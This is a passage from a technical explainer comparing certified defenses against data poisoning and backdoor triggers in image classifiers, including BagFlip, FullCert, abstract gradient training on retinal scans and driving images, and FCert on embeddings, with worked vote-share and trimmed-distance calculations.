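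The share of votes that the proof requires can explain this failure. Suppose the training data are clean and the attacker changes one feature of the test input. If pixels have two levels and BagFlip flips 20% of them, the winning class needs more than 87.5% of the votes. CIFAR-10 values have four levels, and the models stay accurate only if BagFlip flips far fewer of them. With 5% flipped, the winning class needs more than 99.1%. But when the allowed risk of error has to cover 10,000 test images, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models establishes a share of only about 98.2%, so no prediction can be certified. With 10% flipped, the requirement falls to 98.1%, which only a unanimous vote would meet.

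BagFlip did better on two classes of CIFAR-10. With 30% flips, its certified accuracy was 41.0% when the attacker could change none of the training images and 29.2% when the attacker could change 0.2% of them. Separating two classes is easier, so the models tolerated more noise. Raising the flips from 20% to 30% lowered ordinary accuracy only from 73.1% to 71.7% and lowered the required share of the votes from 95.8% to 92.9%.

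The statistical test was also more lenient in the two-class experiment. To match the conditions of RAB, the method with Gaussian noise, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 0.1% risk of error for each prediction instead of dividing that risk among all the test images. With this allowance, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models establishes that the winning class's true share of the vote is at least 99.3%. The gap between the two-class and ten-class results therefore overstates how much harder the ten-class task is.

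The two-class experiment also started from poisoned data, with triggers planted in 10% of the training images. The certificates show that changing another 0.2% of the images would not alter a prediction. They don't cover removing all the triggers, which would mean changing 10% of the images.

Real triggers usually cover more than one pixel. The next table shows the share of the votes that the winning class must exceed for larger changes to black-and-white images, again assuming clean training data.

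| Pixels changed in the test image | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 90.6% |
| 4, such as a 2 × 2 patch | 99.3% | 94.4% |
| 9, such as a 3 × 3 patch | 99.99% | 99.3% |

With 1,000 models and the 98.2% ceiling, BagFlip with 20% flips cannot certify any MNIST prediction against three changed pixels. With 30% flips, it could certify predictions against a 2 × 2 patch but not a 3 × 3 patch. Training 10,000 models would raise the ceiling to about 99.8%, but the models would still have to agree almost perfectly while classifying images with nearly a third of their pixels flipped. Poisoned training data would raise all these requirements.

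### Changes smaller than one grey level

Lorenz and colleagues used FullCert to train a small network on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, allowing the attacker to shift every pixel of every training and test image by up to 0.0001. The network had an accuracy of about 50% with its initial random weights and reached a certified accuracy of 60% after training. The two digits are easy to tell apart, so this is a weak result for such a small attack.

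As on Two-Moons, pretraining the network on 100 clean images raised the final certified accuracy, but the gain from certified training shrank as the starting accuracy rose. Most of the best networks' performance therefore came from the clean images.

The two teams may not have used the same data. Lorenz and colleagues report 11,831 training images and 1,938 test images of the two digits, while Zhang and colleagues report 13,007 and 2,163.

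If pixels run from 0 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels are 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart, which is 39 times the limit of 0.0001. An attacker who has to submit ordinary image files therefore cannot change even one pixel by one level without exceeding the limit. The only allowed dataset is the original one, so every prediction is safe without any defense. FullCert still fails to certify many of these predictions, because its ranges include all the values between the levels and widen during training.

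The certificate is informative when small decimal changes can occur. An image with 16 bits per pixel has 65,536 levels, so a limit of 0.0001 allows a shift of six levels in either direction. With 12 bits there are 4,096 levels, and the limit is again smaller than the gap between two adjacent levels. Small changes can also arise after software loads the file. For example, two programs may resize the same photograph and produce pixel values that differ in the fourth decimal place.

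FullCert would need a limit of at least 0.0039 to cover the smallest possible change to an ordinary image file. Lorenz and colleagues suggest restricting the attacker to part of the data as one way to certify larger changes.

### Retinal scans

*Abstract gradient training* restricts the attacker in this way, and its experiments on medical images simplify the problem further by certifying only the last stage of training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* describes a test on OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans with one normal and three abnormal classes. The network classified scans as normal or abnormal. It had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by a dense layer of 100 units.

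The researchers first trained the whole network on scans they assumed were clean, leaving out the rarest abnormal class, drusen (deposits under the retina). They then froze the convolutional layers and retrained the dense part on batches of 6,000 scans. Half of the scans in each batch showed drusen, and only those could be poisoned.

Freezing the convolutional layers keeps their weights exact, so these layers add no new uncertainty from one training step to the next. Pixel ranges still have to pass through them, as in test-time certification. The researchers also used a robust training method in the first stage, so that small changes to a scan would have little effect on the frozen layers' output.

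The network's accuracy before retraining is a useful benchmark for its certified accuracy afterward. If the certified accuracy is higher, retraining on the suspect scans was worthwhile even under the worst allowed attack. If it is lower, the owner can't rule out that retraining made the network less accurate.

When the attacker could change only pixels, certified accuracy fell to this benchmark at a shift of about 0.02 in roughly 500 scans per batch, or about a sixth of the drusen scans. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that shift is about five grey levels, so this certificate covers changes an attacker could make to ordinary image files.

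When the attacker could change only labels, the benchmark was reached at about 600 scans per batch, or a fifth of the drusen scans. Certificates were weaker against an attacker who could replace both scans and labels without limit. In a separate test, the researchers relabeled randomly selected drusen scans as "normal". Accuracy dropped considerably but stayed within the certified limits.

Robustness to backdoor attacks was much harder to certify. The attacker could make the same shift in the training scans and the test scan. Even without any poisoned training data, a shift of 0.009 in the test scan, a little over two grey levels, pushed certified accuracy below 50%. The main weakness was the network's sensitivity to altered test inputs. A more precise test-time verification tool could improve the result, because the ranges for the trained weights remain valid whichever tool checks the predictions.

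### Driving images

A second experiment in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* used PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. The researchers first trained it on five videos from a self-driving dataset and assumed these videos were clean. They then kept the convolutional layers fixed and retrained the dense layers on a sixth video with difficult lighting.

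In this test, the attacker could change only the labels, which were real-valued steering angles. An attacker might, for instance, shift the angle by up to 0.01 in 300 examples per batch. The camera images were trusted, so the frozen layers turned each one into an exact list of numbers, and the type of pixel did not affect the certificate.

Retraining improved the predictions on the sixth video. The certificate gave an upper limit on the mean squared error and a range for each predicted steering angle. Both loosened as the number of altered labels grew, and much faster when each label could change more. Such a range can be more useful than a certified class because an engineer can check whether every angle in it would keep the car in its lane.

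Both experiments use more realistic images than FullCert's, but neither certifies a network's training from beginning to end. The guarantees do not cover poisoning of the data used in the first stage.

The same paper includes a rare comparison of bound propagation and voting under the same kind of attack, in which the attacker could change MNIST labels but not images. Abstract gradient training gave better certificates than LabelFlip only when few labels could change, and it never did better than Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method. However, Deep Partition Aggregation needed 3,000 models, while abstract gradient training certified a single model.

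### Classifying images by their embeddings

Many developers now train a small classifier on image embeddings instead of training one from raw pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a large pretrained network produces from an image. Images with similar content usually have similar embeddings.

The small classifier's inputs are real-valued in practice, even though the pixels are discrete. A 32 × 32 colour photograph has 3,072 colour values, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible photographs, and the embedding can take an enormous number of values. Rounding the embedding's entries into a few bins would let BagFlip process them, but its limit of one changed feature would no longer describe a one-pixel attack, because changing one pixel can alter every entry and move many of them into other bins.

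A small change to the pixels can also change the embedding a lot. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes an attack that slightly changes a training image so that its embedding closely matches that of a chosen test image. The training image still looks normal and has the correct label, but a classifier trained on its embedding is likely to give the test image that label too.

Bound propagation could follow the pixel changes through the pretrained network, as in the experiment with retinal scans, but the ranges it computes tend to become very wide in deep networks. The alternative is to assume the attacker can change the embeddings of a few images in any way. Bagging, Deep Partition Aggregation, and abstract gradient training with gradient clipping can all certify models against such an attacker.

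FCert also allows unlimited changes, but it is designed for tasks with only a few labelled images per class. Splitting so few images among many models works badly. With 25 images and five models, each model would learn from about five images, and even a unanimous vote could withstand only one edited image. FCert instead uses all the images and relies on the embeddings to separate the classes.

To classify a new image, FCert measures the distance between its embedding and that of every labelled image. For each class, it sorts the distances, discards equal numbers of the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. It predicts the class with the smallest average.

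Suppose there are two classes with five images each, and FCert discards the two smallest and two largest distances in each class. The average for each class is then the middle distance.

| Class | Sorted distances to the new image | Middle distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Cat | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |

FCert predicts "dog". An attacker who replaces one dog image can raise the middle distance for dogs from 3 to at most 4, whatever the new image is, and replacing one cat image can lower the middle distance for cats from 6 to no less than 5. The distance for dogs is still smaller, so the prediction withstands one poisoned image in each class. With two poisoned images in each class, the worst case is 5 for dogs and 4 for cats, and the certificate fails.

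The prediction is safe if the attacker can change only two images in total. Changing two dog images gives 5 against 6, changing one of each gives 4 against 5, and changing two cat images gives 3 against 4. Wang and colleagues certify both kinds of attack, so readers need to check whether a stated number applies to each class or to the whole dataset.

In general, suppose each class has K images and FCert discards the K′ smallest and K′ largest distances. If an attacker changes T images of the winning class, with T no larger than K′, that class's average can rise at most to the average of the distances in positions K′ + 1 + T to K − K′ + T. If the attacker changes T images of a competing class, its average can fall at most to the average of the distances in positions K′ + 1 − T to K − K′ − T. The prediction is certified if the winner's highest possible average is smaller than every competitor's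 lowest possible average.

This guarantee involves no random sampling, so it holds with certainty. It is also tight, because an attacker who may change one more image than the certified number can always cause a tie or a different prediction. The attacker doesn't need specially designed images. In the example, replacing the third dog image with a copy of the fifth raises the middle distance from 3 to 4.

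FCert can tolerate a large share of poisoned images but only a small number. With five images per class, it can withstand at most two poisoned images in each class, which would be 10 of the 25 images in a five-class task. The proof assumes that each class still has five images after the attack, which is reasonable if the user chooses how many to collect.

Wang and colleagues tested FCert on photographs of birds and on two sets of everyday objects and animals. They used embeddings from CLIP, trained by OpenAI on 400 million image-caption pairs, and DINOv2, trained by Meta on 142 million images. Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as standard methods for small datasets, and its certificates were stronger than those of bagging, Deep Partition Aggregation and a nearest-neighbour method. But each standard test used only 100 test images, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

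FCert's certificate covers the labelled images but not the pretrained network. CLIP's training images came from the internet, and an attacker who poisoned some of them might have altered the embeddings of every image in the task. The certificate also assumes that the test image is unchanged, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who adds a patch to it.
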